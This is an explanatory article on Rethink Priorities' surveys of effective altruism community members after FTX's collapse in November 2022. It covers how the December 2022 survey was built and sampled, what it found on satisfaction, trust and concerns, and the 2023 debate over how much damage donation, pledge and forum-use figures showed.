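# Rethink Priorities' surveys of the effective altruism community after the FTX collapse

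## The FTX collapse and how the December 2022 survey was made

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then do it. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. The following month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, asked members how satisfied they were with the EA community and whom in it they still trusted. It asked some of these questions again a year later and in 2024. People in the movement have since argued over how much damage the answers reveal.

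Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis started Rethink Priorities in 2018 as a six-month experiment, with $12,500 of their own money. By late 2022 it had 58 permanent staff and expected to spend about $7.5 million that year, according to its annual review (Rethink Priorities, 2022). Most of the staff worked on animal welfare, global health and risks to humanity's long-term future. Surveys and research on the effective altruism movement itself took about a tenth of staff time. The best known product of this work is the EA Survey, a recurring, voluntary questionnaire with some questions that date from 2014. Anyone who identifies, "however loosely", as an effective altruist is invited to take it.

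The December questions covered trust in three bodies: the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's online forum and supports local groups; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which makes grants. Rethink Priorities calls such bodies "meta organisations" because they build or fund the movement. The three are closely connected. The reference entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists CEA and 80,000 Hours as projects of the same parent, Effective Ventures, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* names 80,000 Hours as an Open Philanthropy grantee.

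### The collapse

News of FTX's troubles broke over about ten days in early November 2022. Gamboa (2022), in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, placed the bankruptcy in the week before 14 November and noted that Bankman-Fried's net worth, estimated at $24 billion earlier that year, was almost entirely gone. Many customers could not withdraw their money. A jury did not convict Bankman-Fried of fraud until November 2023, so claims about what had happened to customers' deposits were still allegations when respondents filled in the December 2022 survey.

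According to the FTX Foundation's own account of him, which survives in Cypherhunter's *Future Fund*, Bankman-Fried set out at the age of 20 to make as much money as he could in order to give it all away. The effective altruism movement had promoted this career plan as "earning to give". In early 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund, which made grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, such as work on AI safety and pandemic prevention. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could give up to $1 billion, according to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, advised the fund (Fortune, 2022).

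The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. The FTX Foundation and related nonprofits had by their own count given $190 million by then, so organisations across the movement had budgets and hiring plans that depended on this money. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and EA community building while it worked out how much to raise its standards, according to its staff in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. It later opened a programme for grantees affected by the Future Fund's collapse.

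Respondents in December therefore had several reasons to be unhappy, which a single satisfaction score cannot distinguish. Some had lost a grant or a job prospect, some were angry at leaders who had been close to Bankman-Fried, and others were embarrassed by the publicity.

### Adding questions to an open survey

Rethink Priorities opened the 2022 EA Survey at the end of October, before news of FTX's collapse broke. It had planned to close the survey on 1 December but moved the deadline to 31 December, according to its *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022). The survey therefore included satisfaction scores that some people had recorded before the collapse, which the researchers could not have collected afterwards.

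CEA and Rethink Priorities announced the additional questions on 2 December. From then on, people taking the EA Survey for the first time could choose to answer an extra section on FTX. People who had already taken the survey could answer only the FTX questions in a separate short form. Testers needed less than 15 minutes for the full version, and less than five for the short form if they logged in to an account with their earlier answers saved. Both forms closed on 1 January 2023, and Rethink Priorities published the results on 15 March.

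In *Announcing FTX Community Response Survey* (2022), CEA staff said they were seeking a "broad but shallow understanding" of how effective altruists around the world felt after the crisis, to complement other attempts to find out. They gave two reasons for attaching the questions to the EA Survey. It already collected demographic details that would help the analysis, and they expected more people to respond to one combined form than to a new one.

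The questions themselves fell into several blocks, which Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* sets out:

- Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the EA community, and then the satisfaction they remembered having at the start of November, before the crisis.
- They indicated whether the crisis had given them concerns about meta organisations, the leaders of those organisations, the community and its norms, or the principles of effective altruism.
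- They agreed or disagreed with six statements, on their mental health, on associating publicly with EA, and on how the community had responded and should respond.
- They rated their trust in CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, and reported whether they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, leaving aside employees of FTX and of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.
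- In an open question, they described the actions they wanted from EA organisations or leaders over the next few months. Only 411 people answered it.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) gives the satisfaction scale as 1, "very dissatisfied", to 10, "very satisfied". The remembered score for early November is weaker evidence than a score given at the time, because people who are upset in December may remember being more or less satisfied than they were.

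Rethink Priorities also compared groups of respondents, including by their *engagement* and by their ratings of *longtermist* and *neartermist* causes. Respondents reported their own engagement, or involvement in effective altruism, on a scale whose levels mix how much they have read, how far they apply EA ideas and what they have done about them. The researchers averaged each person's ratings within two sets of causes. The longtermist set was biosecurity, nuclear security, AI risk and existential risk in general, and the neartermist set was global poverty and mental health. A respondent could rate both sets highly. The researchers warned that "neartermist" is a label of convenience, since someone may favour work on poverty because the evidence for it is firmer, and care about future generations as much as anyone.

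Almost as soon as the announcement was posted, one reader objected that statements such as wanting the community to "look very different" or to "spend significant time" on the crisis were too strong, which narrowed the useful range of the answer scale. The objection is reasonable, because four of the six statements contain "very", "significant" or "substantially". Someone who wanted moderate reform could disagree that the community should look *very* different, and so give the same answer as someone who wanted none. The statement about time also asks respondents to accept less time for the community's other priorities. Low agreement with either statement is therefore weak evidence that respondents were content.

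### Who answered

No list of effective altruists exists from which to draw a random sample, so Rethink Priorities recruits through newsletters, social media, local groups and the movement's forum. It cannot correct the results by weighting them, as pollsters do with census figures, because nobody knows the true make-up of the community. Sampling the general public finds too few effective altruists. In a survey of 6,000 Americans, the organisation found only about 150 people who plausibly knew what effective altruism was, of whom one to three seemed to have any real engagement with it.

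The 2022 EA Survey had 3,567 complete responses. Of these respondents, 1,012 were willing to answer the FTX section, and 300 people completed the separate form, for a total of 1,312. Rethink Priorities reported that 80.1% of those invited to answer the FTX section accepted. Before December, respondents at the same point in the survey were invited to answer unrelated optional questions, and 83.1% accepted. The researchers concluded that few people had avoided the section because it was about FTX.

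That comparison is reassuring about people who were already partway through the survey, but it doesn't cover those who had finished before the FTX questions were added. Their number can be roughly calculated from the published figures.

| Group | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the 2022 EA Survey | 3,567 | Published |
| Met the invitation to the FTX section | about 1,260 | Calculated: 1,012 ÷ 0.801 |
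| Accepted it | 1,012 | Published |
| Had finished the survey earlier | about 2,300 | Calculated: 3,567 − 1,260 |
| Completed the separate form | 300 | Published |
| Whole FTX sample | 1,312 | Published |

At most about 13% of the 2,300 earlier respondents returned to answer through the separate form, which had 300 users, some of whom may never have taken the main survey. In the other group in the FTX sample, four in five agreed to answer. A lower rate is expected for the separate form, since ticking "continue" is easier than noticing an announcement and opening a new form. But it leaves much more room for self-selection, and the people who made the effort may have felt more strongly about FTX, in either direction, than those who did not.

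The returners make up 23% of the sample, which limits their effect on the averages. Had they been a full point less satisfied than everyone else, they would have pulled the average down by about 0.23 points. The roughly 2,000 earlier respondents who did not return are a larger source of uncertainty.

Men were more likely than "non-men" to accept the FTX section, at 81.9% against 76.3%. Rethink Priorities used "non-men" to combine women, non-binary respondents and those who described their gender in their own words. Non-men had been more likely to accept the earlier optional questions, at 85.7% against 81.8% for men, so the small overall fall in acceptance came entirely from non-men. This matters somewhat because men were less worried about several of the survey's subjects. It probably did not distort the totals much, since men made up 66.2% of the full sample according to the demographic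 report *EA Survey 2022*, and acceptance rates like these would raise their share to about 68%.

More engaged respondents were also more likely to accept, but engaged people tend to take the EA Survey early, and most of the FTX sample took it late. Rethink Priorities did not publish a figure for the net effect, but it says that moderately and highly engaged people dominate the sample, as they do in every EA Survey. It found no significant difference in willingness by age or race. People who gave higher ratings to causes of either kind were less likely to answer, and those who rated both kinds highly, a group that included disproportionately many newcomers, were substantially less likely to do so. Rethink Priorities also acknowledged that some of the people the crisis hit hardest might have left the community and never seen the survey.

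### Ties between the surveyors and the surveyed

CEA helped make a survey that measured trust in CEA. It collaborated on the FTX questions and provided the $1,000 prize that one random respondent to the main survey could direct to a charity. A few employees of CEA and Rethink Priorities could see the raw data. The announcement disclosed this access, so respondents who worked for CEA or hoped for its support had a reason to soften their answers. Nobody has measured whether any did. Any effect most likely made trust in CEA look higher than it was, but CEA was still the least trusted of the three.

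Open Philanthropy has funded Rethink Priorities since about 2019. In 2022, outside bodies commissioned about a third of Rethink Priorities' research projects, and Open Philanthropy was the main client for these. The survey team itself received more than 15 substantial commissions from core EA and longtermist organisations within a year. The team therefore had an interest in good relations with the organisations it asked about. It also had the contacts and mailing lists that made the survey possible, which no outside pollster had.

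Rethink Priorities had also taken FTX money. In September 2022, Moss and Jamie E (2022) wrote in *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA* that a Future Fund grant had made the project, a monthly poll of the American public, possible. On 23 November, Rowe, Wildeford and Davis (2022) wrote in *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that lawyers were examining whether a bankruptcy court might claw back past donations from "FTX-related sources". They added that the surveys team's strategy had partly depended on FTX funding and that they had mostly paused further hiring for the team. Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2022 later disclosed that the organisation had received contributions "directly and indirectly" from an unnamed bankrupt entity. By July 2023, Rethink Priorities had received no demand for repayment and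 saw no significant risk of one.

David Moss wrote the report on the December results with his colleague Willem Sleegers. He had also co-written the EA Pulse announcement and was one of the leaders named on the November statement. He and his team were measuring the effects of a crisis in which their own organisation had lost a funder.

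## What respondents said in December 2022

Respondents were less satisfied with the EA community after FTX collapsed than before. About half had concerns about the movement's organisations, leaders or norms as a result. Most still trusted the organisations, and only a quarter had concerns about the principles of effective altruism.

### Satisfaction

Rethink Priorities found that respondents in December rated their current satisfaction 0.54 points lower, on average, than they remembered it being at the start of November. The median fell from 8 to 7, but the average better shows the size of the fall because medians on a whole-number scale tend to move in whole steps.

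Satisfaction scores in the 2022 EA Survey had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, of about 1.7 points. The fall was therefore about a third of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a fall of this size would move a person from the average in early November to below about 63% of the earlier scores. The average does not show how many people changed their minds, because it would fall by the same amount if half of respondents dropped by one point each or if one in ten dropped by five.

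Rethink Priorities could also use scores that people had given at the time, because the survey opened before the news broke. The researchers plotted each person's satisfaction against the day they answered, and fitted a generalized additive model, which draws a smooth curve through scattered points. The curve fell after the crisis began. A straight line would have forced satisfaction to change at a constant rate. The model lets the curve bend with the scores but penalises excessive wiggles, so that one day of low scores does not produce a dip.

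The main survey also recorded a fall in satisfaction. People who answered it after the collapse had a mean satisfaction of 6.95, against 7.16 for all 2022 respondents and 7.26 in 2020, according to the satisfaction report in the *EA Survey 2022* series. The gap between 6.95 and 7.16 understates the fall because the higher figure includes the people who answered after the collapse. They made up at least 35% of the total, since about 1,260 of the 3,567 respondents reached the FTX section in December. Everyone else must therefore have averaged at least 7.27, so the recorded fall was at least about 0.32 points. It would match the recalled fall of 0.54 if about 61% of respondents answered after the collapse.

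When a reader asked how satisfaction compared with previous surveys, Rethink Priorities separated the 2022 scores from before and after the collapse and adjusted for engagement. Satisfaction was slightly higher than in 2020 before the collapse and lower than in 2020 after it. All of these differences were statistically significant. Comparing 2020 directly with late 2022 understates the fall, because satisfaction had risen in between.

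### Whether FTX caused the fall

The researchers concluded that the crisis "had decreased satisfaction", but different people answered in December than in October. Engaged respondents tend to take the survey early and are more satisfied, averaging 7.40 in the 2022 survey against 6.84 for less engaged respondents. Average satisfaction would therefore have gradually fallen during the survey even without a crisis.

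The researchers checked this by looking at each level of engagement separately, and satisfaction fell at every level. The published averages also suggest that engagement could explain only a small part of the fall. If the share of highly engaged people had dropped by 20 percentage points between the early and late responses, average satisfaction would have fallen by about 0.11 points.

A colleague at Rethink Priorities noticed that the satisfaction curve seemed to slope slightly downwards before the collapse. If satisfaction was already declining, FTX could not explain all of the later fall. The colleague suggested saying instead that the crisis "was associated with, and may have caused" lower satisfaction.

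Sleegers replied that the early slope came mostly from the model. A smooth curve cannot drop abruptly, so low scores from after the collapse pull it down in the days before. Sleegers found no such decline when looking only at responses from before about 9 November. This answers the objection well, but the survey had been open for less than two weeks by then, so only a fairly steep decline would have shown up.

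Sleegers was more worried about who had answered. Besides the difference in engagement, FTX might have prompted unhappy people to take the survey and express their dissatisfaction. Comparing people with the same level of engagement does not solve this, because unhappy and contented people can be equally engaged. Sleegers accepted that the survey's design made it hard to determine what caused the fall. But the recalled scores, the loss of trust and the concerns that respondents explicitly linked to FTX supported the same conclusion, which the colleague agreed was fair.

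The agreement between the recalled and recorded scores is persuasive because they have different weaknesses. The recorded scores come from different people at different times, so a late influx of unhappy respondents could produce a fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The recalled scores rule this out by comparing each person with their own past, but they depend on memory, and a questionnaire about FTX may have encouraged respondents to report a contrast. Both measures leave out anyone who had already left the movement.

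The FTX collapse very likely lowered satisfaction. Any other explanation would need a different cause that reduced satisfaction in the same few weeks, and nobody in the exchange proposed one. The size of the effect is less certain.

### Concerns and trust

Most respondents agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about meta organisations (58%) and about the community and its norms (55%), and 48% had concerns about the leaders of meta organisations. Only 25% had concerns about the principles or philosophy of effective altruism, and 66% disagreed that the crisis had given them any. Rethink Priorities found this "somewhat reassuring" because respondents had largely kept their belief in the ideas.

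That is a fair description of the people who answered, but anyone who had rejected the ideas outright was unlikely to fill in an EA survey a month later. The word "concerns" could also cover both a passing doubt about an organisation and a conviction that it should close. The questions covered only concerns the crisis had caused, so a long-standing critic of CEA could truthfully disagree with them.

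Large majorities tended to trust each of the three organisations in the survey. Average trust was highest for Open Philanthropy, followed by 80,000 Hours and then CEA, which also attracted more distrust than the other two. The researchers had not asked these questions before the crisis, so the results don't show whether CEA lost more trust because of FTX or had less to begin with.

In a separate question, 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in EA public figures or leadership. That is well below the 48% who had concerns about leaders, so a sizeable group was worried about leaders but had not lost much trust in them. The two questions also covered different people, since a public figure may be a writer or philosopher who runs none of the meta organisations.

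### How the community should respond

Respondents were more positive than negative about how the community had handled the crisis so far, but they disagreed about what it should do next.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community has responded well so far | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| It should spend significant time on the crisis, at a cost to other priorities | 47% | 37% | 16% |
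| It should look very different as a result | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Rethink Priorities described the first result as perhaps the most reassuring, and suggested that respondents who took no side were ambivalent or unsure. Uncertainty would be understandable, since the facts about FTX were still emerging in December and "the EA community" could mean CEA's leaders, the writers on the movement's forum or a respondent's own local group.

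The third statement is strongly worded, so the 42% who disagreed with it may include people who wanted moderate reform. Agreement is easier to interpret. Nearly two in five respondents, most of them already well involved in the movement, wanted it to change a great deal.

The statement did not specify what kind of change they wanted, so some may have wanted stricter oversight of donors and others less emphasis on longtermist causes. Respondents could explain their views in an open question about what organisations and leaders should do. Conor McGurk helped to sort the 411 written answers into themes, and one answer could count towards several. The researchers warned that the counts might greatly understate support for an action, because they include only people who thought of it unprompted. Fewer than a third of the FTX sample wrote anything, and those who did probably had stronger views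 than the rest.

### Personal effects and plans to stay

Thirty-eight percent of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. Rethink Priorities leaves out the word "publicly" when it reports this result, which makes it sound more like a measure of people leaving. Someone could remove effective altruism from an online profile and still donate, attend meetings and work for an EA organisation.

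Their caution does not seem to reflect a wider public backlash. Rethink Priorities told a reader that its other surveys of Americans had found no large rise in awareness of effective altruism and no significant increase in negative feeling towards it. The vast majority of people did not know of the movement, and most who knew of it had not heard of FTX, though attitudes appeared to be worse among people who had heard of FTX.

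Thirteen percent of respondents agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected substantial harm in the long term. The researchers called both percentages very small. That description fits the 4% better than the 13%, which would be about 170 people if the whole sample answered.

The main survey asked more broadly how all of a person's experiences with effective altruism had affected their mental health. More people reported an improvement (36.8%) than a decline (16.4%), and 36.0% reported no change. These answers cover years of involvement, so they do not isolate the effect of FTX.

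In the main survey, *EA Survey 2022*, 84.1% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be part of the EA community in three years, 10.9% put their chances at about even and 5.1% thought it unlikely. These figures are weak evidence about the crisis because they combine answers from before and after the collapse, and roughly two-thirds of respondents had finished the survey before December. If the December respondents had been 10 percentage points less likely than the others to expect to stay, that would have lowered the overall figure by only about 3.5 points.

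There is no matching figure for 2020 either. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* instead reports how particular influences, such as personal contacts or the 80,000 Hours podcast, had affected people's likelihood of staying engaged over the previous year. Fewer than 15% of people who had significant contact with a given influence said it had made them less likely to stay. These results can be used to compare influences, but they do not show how many people expected to remain.

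The researchers thought the 2022 retention figures were probably too optimistic, since people who are leaving the community are less likely to take the survey. They still considered the figures somewhat useful as an early warning of trouble. Satisfaction is not a reliable measure of retention. Recent joiners were more satisfied than people who had been involved for longer, but those who had joined in 2022 were less likely than earlier cohorts to expect to stay. A likely reason is that many of the less committed members of earlier cohorts had already left.

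### Differences between groups

The researchers found no significant difference between groups in how far satisfaction fell. Men were more satisfied than non-men, for example, but satisfaction dropped by a similar amount in both groups. Such tests can miss modest differences, especially when one group is small, but the results do not suggest that a single faction accounted for the fall.

Groups differed in their concerns, their trust and the response they wanted. The table shows how answers varied with each characteristic, and "none" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

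| Answer | Higher longtermist ratings | Higher neartermist ratings | More engaged | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about meta organisations | less | more | more | none |
| Concern about their leaders | less | more | more | none |
| Concern about community and norms | less | more | none | less |
| Concern about EA principles | less | more | less | less |
| Community has responded well | more | less | none | more |
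| Should spend significant time on the crisis | none | more | none | less |
| Should look very different | less | more | less | less |
| Less likely to associate publicly | less | more | none | none |
| Short-term harm to mental health | more | less | more | less |
| Trust in Open Philanthropy | more | none | more | more |
| Trust in 80,000 Hours | more | none | rises, then falls | more |
| Trust in CEA | none | none | rises, then falls | none |

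People who rated longtermist causes higher were more likely to report short-term harm to their mental health, but they were less critical of the movement. One plausible explanation is that the FTX Future Fund had paid for longtermist work, so its collapse directly threatened their jobs and projects. People who favoured neartermist causes were more critical, though they had less money at stake.

Many of those complaints probably predate FTX. Respondents who gave the community low ratings in 2020 most often blamed its choice of causes or its lack of diversity, according to Rethink Priorities. People who favoured longtermist causes were already more satisfied than others that year, and men were about 50% more likely than comparable respondents to report a higher level of satisfaction.

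In 2022, men were still more satisfied than everyone else, averaging 7.31 against 6.93. Satisfaction also still rose with the degree to which respondents rated longtermist causes above neartermist ones. The correlation was 0.25, so this preference accounts for about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Both differences held after the researchers controlled for engagement, age, student status, years in the movement and living in the United States. The December questions covered only concerns that FTX had caused, but people who were already unhappy may have been more inclined to see the crisis as confirmation that they were right to be.

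Highly engaged respondents were more satisfied with the community than others but also more worried about its organisations and leaders, so high satisfaction does not indicate confidence in the people in charge. Trust in CEA and 80,000 Hours rose with engagement but fell among the most engaged, who are most likely to have dealt with these organisations directly.

Age and race made little difference. Older respondents were slightly less concerned about leaders and the community's norms, but the correlations were close to zero (−0.06 and −0.07). Non-white respondents were slightly more concerned about meta organisations and slightly more likely to report short-term harm to their mental health. Across 13 questions, one or two small differences like these could easily arise by chance.

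One reader of the results argued that without reform the movement would become more longtermist and "hardcore", since the people who most wanted change were neartermists and the less engaged. Another added that by the same argument it would become more male. A third objected that the statement about looking "very different" was too vague to support this, because longtermists might also want a broader movement. The gap between engagement levels was small, with mildly engaged respondents averaging about 4.2 on a seven-point scale of agreement and highly engaged respondents about 3.7.

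The retention results support the warning more than the statement does. On another seven-point scale, highly engaged respondents rated their likelihood of staying at 5.66, while less engaged respondents rated theirs at 5.01. Men averaged 5.48 and others 5.26, and people who favoured longtermist causes were also more likely to expect to stay. If people acted on these expectations, the membership would shift in the direction the readers feared. But the figures include answers from before the collapse, so they do not show that FTX would be the cause.

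## The 2023 dispute over how much damage the survey showed

In June 2023 Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, compiled findings from several surveys on attitudes to effective altruism since the collapse. In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, West (2023) concluded that the collapse had not, overall, "impacted sentiments toward EA very much" across members of the movement, university students and the American public taken together. West added that the crisis had still affected people significantly, including their mental health and their trust in EA leaders.

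Other members found the December results alarming. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, published in October by the pseudonymous critic AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), made the most detailed case for alarm. It quoted one of the survey's authors as seeing "a relatively limited reduction in morale". The critic disagreed, and compared the survey answers with figures on donations, pledges and website use.

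### The size of the fall

West wrote that satisfaction had dropped by "0.5-1 points" and still stood at about 7.5 out of 10. West did not explain the range, but it probably runs from the average fall of 0.54 points that Rethink Priorities had reported to the one-point fall in the median. If so, the upper end overstates the fall, because the average is a better measure of it than the median.

The 7.5 seems too high, which would understate the damage. Moss and colleagues later gave average satisfaction at the end of 2022 as 6.99. Adding back the 0.54 drop gives 7.53, so 7.5 looks like the score people remembered from before the collapse. Readers of West's post were therefore probably debating figures that overstated both the drop in satisfaction and its level after the collapse.

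Sarah Levin, one of those readers, thought the drop was big because results on such scales usually fall between about 7 and 9.5. Someone whose satisfaction was 3 out of 10 would probably have left the movement and stopped answering its surveys. The 0.54-point drop is about 22% of Levin's range, compared with 6% of the full scale from 1 to 10. But the EA community's averages are near the bottom of that range or just below it, so the range may not suit this survey. A closer comparison is the 0.56-point gap between highly engaged and less engaged respondents in the 2022 EA Survey, which is about as large as the drop in average satisfaction the crisis caused.

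Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities replied to Levin with figures for individuals. Of the 951 people who gave both a current and a remembered satisfaction score, 43% were less satisfied than before, 53% equally satisfied and 4% more satisfied. Two-thirds of those whose scores fell dropped by a single point, so about 14% of the whole group dropped by two points or more. Elsey called this "quite a striking negative impact".

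Elsey also calculated the *probability of superiority*, which here estimates the share of people who would pick "before" if they had to say when they were more satisfied. It counts everyone whose score fell and half of those whose score stayed the same: 42.7% + (0.5 × 53.2%) = 69.3%. With no effect it would be 50%. Elsey converted the result into about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly double the figure obtained by dividing the average fall by the spread of scores. Elsey's figure is larger because it compares each person with their own past, so a one-point drop shared by many people produces a large effect even if it is small compared with the differences between people.

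The fall was thus widespread and mostly shallow, which gave both sides something to cite.

Readers also disagreed about trust. About a third of respondents had lost substantial trust in leaders, a share Nick Laing thought "super high". Laing also took the half of respondents who had concerns about meta organisations to have lost trust in them, which was a stronger claim than they had made. Michael Plant explained that leaders had gone quiet after the collapse, citing legal reasons, and had announced no major changes more than six months later. Another reader, zchuang, did not want the old trust back because it had "bordered on hero worship". Lower trust counts as damage only if the leaders had deserved the earlier trust, and respondents may have disagreed about that too.

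### Scandals after the survey closed

The December survey closed before more bad news emerged. As AnonymousEAForumAccount recounts, there were allegations that EA leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried's behaviour. Sexual misconduct by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, was revealed, and people criticised how CEA's community health team had handled it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for an old offensive email, but some people found the apology very inadequate. Members also argued more about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford used as a conference venue.

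When the results came out in March 2023, one reader said they expected a survey taken then to look significantly worse. Rethink Priorities replied that it planned a follow-up in two or three months and had permission to contact about 1,600 respondents. It did not run the follow-up until December, so it has no satisfaction scores from the months when morale may have been lowest.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the December results as a final measure of morale. But later results are harder to attribute to FTX, because a survey in March would have combined the effects of the collapse with those of the other scandals, some of which had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried.

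### From attitudes to behaviour

AnonymousEAForumAccount argued that the best test of the survey was what people did next. In December, 38% of respondents said they were less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism, and half of those agreed or strongly agreed. West's post left this result out. The October analysis looked for a matching change in public data, mostly from the dashboards of CEA and of EA Funds, a platform for donating to specialist grantmaking funds. It also covered Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities.

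| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Gained 289 a month from June 2020 | Lost 153 a month from December 2022 to the start of September 2023 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Up on the previous year in every month | Down about 10% on the year in early 2023, and 20% by September |
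| Money given through EA Funds, January to September | 2022 total | 23% lower in 2023 |
| Monthly logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% on the year in October 2022 | Level with the previous year in August 2023 |

The change in the number of EA Funds donors was quick. In the previous five years, there were on average 36% more donors in December than in November, as people gave at the end of the year. In 2022 there were only 6% more. The total donated is a noisier measure, because a few large gifts can change it. The amount given by September 2023 was 57% lower than in 2021, an unusually good year, but 6% higher than in 2020.

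The newsletter's decline was smaller than it looked, since losing 153 subscribers a month shrank a list of more than 58,000 by about a quarter of one percent. Angelina Li of CEA also found an error in the dashboard, which had shown 58,136 subscribers in September when there were 58,742. If the October analysis used the lower number as its endpoint, the true loss was closer to 86 a month. Li thought it more accurate to say that the list had not grown since mid-2023. That was still a clear break from years of steady growth.

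The main exception was 80,000 Hours, where Bella, who worked on outreach, posted figures showing that website visits, podcast listening and applications for career advice had dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. AnonymousEAForumAccount accepted that these figures did not appear to show a big impact from FTX. Attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference, rose in London and fell in the San Francisco Bay Area, though the organisers had also changed venues and cut travel funding.

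### Competing explanations

Matt Sharp agreed that the figures suggested a negative impact but thought the author was too confident that FTX explained them. He said high inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices would also have reduced giving. AnonymousEAForumAccount replied that donor numbers began to fall only after FTX failed, although Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value by October 2022 and US inflation had been rising since the spring of 2021. AnonymousEAForumAccount also argued that crypto prices could not explain why people spent less time on a forum.

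This answers the objection better for the number of donors than for the size of their gifts. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, said the value of large donations had been dropping since early 2022, when financial and crypto markets fell. Many of Giving What We Can's larger donors had made their money in technology or finance.

Cuts in outreach are harder to rule out as an explanation, because they began at the same time as the collapse. West pointed out that CEA and many other EA organisations had paused or reduced their outreach after FTX failed. As part of the legal response, the board of Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of Freeman's team, instructed the team to pause its giving-season campaigns. Pledges may therefore have fallen because fewer people were asked to pledge. AnonymousEAForumAccount replied that the analysis concerned what had happened, not why, and that reduced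 outreach could explain the newsletter figures better than the forum figures. FTX would still be the ultimate cause of these cuts, but the cuts are little evidence of whether members had become disillusioned.

The choice of baseline also matters. In August 2022 William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism, with a large publicity campaign. Monthly views of the movement's main website, previously between 10,000 and 20,000, rose to about 50,000 in October. Bella argued that the second half of 2022 had been a period of unusually fast growth and that 2023 was a return to normal. The author disagreed "pretty strongly", arguing that such growth should have slowed gradually. Instead, forum use abruptly stopped growing, and visits to the website's introductory page fell to their lowest level since records began in 2017. Another reader, Jason, added that public interest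 in the risks of AI had surged in 2023, which should have helped the movement grow.

Bella's reply weakened the claim that many separate measures had worsened at once. Bella believed the newsletter was advertised mainly on the introductory page, so fewer visits to that page would automatically lead to fewer subscribers. The two declines may therefore not be separate pieces of evidence.

Freeman had the most balanced view in the exchange and the most detailed data on pledges. Daily figures showed that new pledges and new donors dropped sharply in mid-November 2022. Freeman thought FTX had done more damage than people in the movement commonly recognised, but that the 70% figure overstated the effect, because pledges bunch around the New Year and spike after publicity such as MacAskill's book tour. Freeman was less worried about the general public than about existing supporters, who had become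 less willing to recommend pledging.

West did not change position and thought that the two sides were "talking past each other". The June conclusion had mainly concerned people outside the movement, while the critic was asking about people inside it. For people inside the movement, West cited CEA's internal estimates, which showed more growth than the public figures did. In a published analysis of 14 organisations, Li found that the number of people at the earliest stage of involvement was on course to grow by 30% in 2023, after growing by 73% in 2022. West also predicted that Rethink Priorities' follow-up would show opinion moving back towards its earlier level. This was wrong on the main measure, average satisfaction, which Moss and colleagues found was 6.77 a year later, slightly below the 6.99 of December 2022.

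### Students and the public

West had stronger evidence about people outside the community. Between November 2022 and February 2023, a survey of university students commissioned by Rethink Priorities found 233 who had encountered effective altruism. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had heard of it. CEA also polled the organisers of university groups in May 2023. On average, they rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10, and the two who mentioned FTX said they had seen no effect.

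Similarly, about 99% of surveyed Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX when asked to define it. But as Jason objected, people have little reason to bring up a scandal in a definition, even if it has lowered their opinion of effective altruism. Asking directly about their concerns would have been a better test.

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for its Pulse project. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 1–2% could explain it even roughly. Sixteen percent had heard of FTX, down three percentage points from the previous summer. Of those who knew of effective altruism, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively, with no reliable change since 2024.

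People who knew of both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement lower than those who knew only of effective altruism, with averages of 4.5 and 5.5 under the looser test of awareness. These averages are probably based on only about 50 to 110 people, given how few Americans know of the movement. Knowing about FTX may have lowered some people's opinion of the movement, but Elsey cautioned that others may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal.

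National averages are also a poor guide to opinion in the small circles where the movement recruits and raises money. Vaidehi Agarwalla suspected that opinion of effective altruism had fallen further among technology workers and AI researchers who knew of the movement but did not belong to it. In June 2023 West knew of no plans to survey them.

### Participation since 2023

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2026) reported that engagement with its programmes declined moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Growth was similar at every level of involvement and well above the target of 7.5–10%. The target for 2026 is 10–15%. The growth in 2025 would make up for an earlier decline of about 17–20%, but CEA described the decline only as "moderate", so it is unclear whether participation has returned to its 2022 peak.

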